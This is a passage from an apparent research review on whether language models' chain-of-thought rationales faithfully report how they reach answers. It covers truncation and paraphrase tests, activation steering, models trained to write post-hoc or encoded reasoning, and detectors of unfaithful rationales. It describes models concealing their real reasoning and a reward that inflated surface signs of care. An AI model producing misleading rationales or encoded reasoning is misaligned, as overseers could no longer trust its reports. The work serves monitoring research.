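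Zaman and Srivastava then sampled more rationales for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, gemma-3-4b-it mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata, extra attempts hardly helped. They conclude that some omissions occur because the rationale is compressed, not because it is false. This is plausible, but an overseer who reads only one rationale would probably miss a hint mentioned in just one of 16. Compression also doesn't account for revisions that substitute new reasons instead of only leaving some out.

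### Changing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes

In an influential set of experiments, reported in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 100 rationales from a 175-billion-parameter model for each question on eight multiple-choice tests and changed the rationales in four ways.

| Change | What happened | What it can detect |
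|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning off early | The answer changed in under 10% of cases on three science tests and over 60% on algebra problems | Reasoning written after the answer is settled |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | Tests ranked in nearly the same order | A model that ignores its own reasoning |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | Accuracy did not rise above the level without reasoning | Unstated computation that needs only the extra length |
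| Reword the beginning and let the model continue | Accuracy stayed almost the same | Information hidden in the choice of words |

The rewording test most closely resembles revision. A separate model paraphrased the reasoning without seeing the question, so it couldn't add a solution of its own. The researchers reworded only the beginning of the reasoning because the last steps usually state the answer. The model being tested would have copied that answer, as a model can in Self-Rewriting's check.

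The stable accuracy suggests that the model wasn't relying on a hidden code in its wording, so a careful paraphrase can preserve everything the model uses. But stable accuracy doesn't show that the paraphrases kept the argument. In the original version of the published example, "the only similarity" between light and sound is that they are both waves. In the paraphrase, they are similar in that respect but different in many others, which omits the word "only" that presumably helped to rule out the other options.

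The first two tests show how much the answer depends on the text, which varied with both the model and the task. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the larger model could often predict the answer without reasoning. They also point out that reasoning written after the decision may still describe it correctly, and that they had no independent record of the model's real process to compare with the text.

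### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such a record inside the model. They gave five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. They recorded the model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, and calculated

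w = average activity before "yes" answers − average activity before "no" answers

The list of numbers w is a direction in the space of possible activity. On new questions, the researchers predicted the answer from how closely the activity lined up with w. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5. AUC was at least 0.988 for all five models on questions about anachronisms and social behavior. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on sports and from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where the models benefited most from reasoning.

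A prediction can succeed without w having any influence, so Cox and colleagues also changed the activity while the model was writing:

new activity = old activity + αw

A positive α pushes the model toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". These pushes reversed correct answers more often than pushes of equal size in random directions. In one case, the model at first correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw to be implausible. After the push, it wrote that Messi "is a basketball player" and concluded that the sentence was plausible.

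In a sample of 200 reversed answers, a judge model found 47 rationales with false premises that supported the new answer. Another 40 had true premises that did not support the new answer. In one of these, the model stated that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. Another 108 rationales had both faults.

The mismatch between the reasons and the answer in the rationale about limes is a sign to an overseer that something other than the stated reasons decided the answer. A reviser that had to remove such mismatches, as EvolvR's does, would need to invent a reason why the limes were not the cheapest. The revised argument would support its conclusion, but the overseer would no longer have that sign.

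In the steering experiment, the researchers kept intervening while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have influenced the choice of "yes" or "no" directly and not only an earlier decision. An early answer can also change. When the researchers replaced correct reasoning about anachronisms with a misleading version, the models changed their answers in 52% to 78% of cases. In GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model they tried, the early answer was harder to read on three of the four tasks, and steering had almost no effect. The results therefore apply mainly to models that write short rationales, and a reasoning model's text may have more influence on its answer.

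### Models trained to have known faults

Researchers can also get around the missing record by training a model to have a known fault and checking whether a test detects it. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Olmo-3-7B-Think on three kinds of puzzle, with 5,000 examples of each. One version received the correct answer in its prompt and learned to produce post-hoc reasoning for it. Another wrote its reasoning in a code. A third wrote reasoning about an unrelated puzzle before giving its answer.

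The researchers then compared the probability of the model's answer before and after a change to the reasoning. For the necessity score, they removed the reasoning:

necessity = (log p − log p₀) / −(log p + log p₀)

Here p is the answer's probability with the reasoning, and p₀ is its probability without it. If p is 0.9 and p₀ is 0.05, the score is about 0.93, so the answer depended on the reasoning. If both are 0.9, the score is 0. For two similar scores, the reasoning is replaced with a paraphrase or with reasoning about an unrelated problem.

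Each score mostly detected the fault it was designed for. The necessity score fell for the post-hoc model, paraphrasing hurt the model that encoded its reasoning, and the model trained on unrelated reasoning depended less on the content of its reasoning. The effect of paraphrasing was clearest early in training, and on one of the puzzles it later faded.

The post-hoc result is less impressive than it sounds because Liu and colleagues left the correct answer in that model's prompt when they removed its reasoning, so the model only had to copy it. The test detects a model that can see the answer, as EvolvR's first-draft writer can. The experiment doesn't show whether the test would also detect a model that had settled on an answer by itself.

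A developer could adapt the paraphrase score by replacing the paraphrase with a revised rationale. A large drop would show that the revision had removed something the model used. A score near 0 would be much harder to interpret, because a model that ignores the content of its reasoning also scores near 0. Like the anchoring measures, these scores reflect how strongly a text and an answer depend on each other, not whether the text is a true account.

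### Post-hoc reasoning and broken reasoning

In *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to judge whether individual rationales were faithful. They collected more than 1,000 rationales from four models on questions about logic, facts, algebra and biology, and had two experts label each one faithful or unfaithful. They divide unfaithful rationales into two kinds. What they call post-hoc reasoning rationalizes an answer, often by elaborating on one option and neglecting the others. A spurious chain looks coherent but has no real causal connection to the question or the answer, for instance because it skips an essential step or reverses a conclusion without explanation. About 42% of the unfaithful rationales were post-hoc and 58% were spurious.

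Of the 790 rationales that ended in a correct answer, the experts labeled 185 unfaithful. A correctness filter would have kept those 185 and discarded 189 rationales that the experts considered faithful but that ended in a wrong answer.

The researchers then tested eleven methods for automatically detecting unfaithful rationales. The table gives F1 scores for three of these methods and for random guessing, averaged over the four subjects. A high F1 score, out of a perfect 100, means that a method finds most of the unfaithful rationales and raises few false alarms.

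| Model that wrote the rationale | Random guess | Paraphrase test | Inserted mistakes | Judge reads the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.8 | 45.0 | 56.7 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 33.2 | 47.5 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.7 | 40.9 | 35.1 | 57.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.4 | 39.2 | 40.1 | 47.4 |

The model that only read the rationale did best, though it did less well on rationales from the two stronger writers. Its lead may come partly from the labels. The experts couldn't observe the models' internal processes, so they relied on visible signs in the text, and the judging model's instructions describe many of the same signs. A test that changes the reasoning could be right about a rationale and still be marked wrong for disagreeing with the experts.

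Some of the labels are also debatable. In one example, a model explains that "coma" comes from a Greek word for deep sleep and concludes that it was never an abbreviation. The experts labeled this an unexplained reversal, although the conclusion seems to follow.

These signs are even less reliable after revision. A reviser can fill in a skipped step, explain a sudden reversal and discuss the rejected options more fully. Experts and judges would then be more likely to call the rationale faithful, although the revision adds no information about how the model reached its answer. If the reviser also had to keep the conclusion, the revision would turn a spurious chain into post-hoc reasoning that is harder to detect.

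### Measuring readability and faithfulness separately

Clear reasoning and faithful reasoning can go together. In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) present a training method of the same name that teaches a model to restate the problem, list the facts and make a plan before it reasons, and to assess its own solution afterwards. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes this way and compared them with models trained on the same amount of ordinary reasoning. A judge model found the ReFIne models' reasoning easier to follow in most comparisons at every size.

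To test faithfulness, the researchers told the models that a professor had given the correct answer. They then counted how often a model mentioned this hint on the problems it had failed before and now solved. These are the results for the models with 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Ordinary training | ReFIne |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 66% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond | 82% | 86% |
| MATH-500 | 78% | 93% |
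| GSM8K | 89% | 97% |

The difference on GPQA Diamond is small compared with the variation between runs, but the other differences favor ReFIne. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the list of facts, where the model tends to include the hint. If so, the model discloses more because it has a place to record what it used, and better prose alone might not do the same. ReFIne also shapes the reasoning before the model answers, while a reviser edits it afterwards and can only list a hint it has access to.

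Another part of the experiment shows that visible signs of good reasoning can increase without the reasoning improving. During reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward for using the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" in its main reasoning. On MATH-500, the share of the 8-billion-parameter model's responses that referred back to the facts rose from 48% to 97%. The share in which the reasoning kept to the listed facts, according to a judge, was 99% before and 98% after. The model was already keeping to its facts, so a reader could be misled by taking the extra references as a sign of more careful reasoning.

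Readable reasoning is also not necessarily better for training. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, fine-tuned four models to answer questions about which events happened at the same time. They trained on either DeepSeek-R1's original reasoning, summaries of it in under 100 words, explanations written after the answer, or short derivations that a program assembled from the source passage. Three of the four models were most accurate when trained on the original reasoning. The program's derivations were among the worst training data, even though every step was correct.

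One hundred people then rated the texts, 25 for each kind. The original reasoning scored 3.46 out of 5 for how easy each step was to follow, the explanations 4.28, the summaries 4.54 and the program's derivations 4.84. Rewriting DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as a summary made it easier to follow but usually worse to train on. The summaries were also much shorter, so missing content, as well as the change in style, may explain the worse training results.

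The participants also rated whether the reasoning helped them understand why the model had reached its conclusion. The program's derivations scored highest on this question too, at 4.86. The program wrote them without access to any model's reasoning, so they couldn't explain how a model had reached its conclusion. People who read a clear revision may feel equally sure that they understand the model, whether or not the revision describes what the model did.
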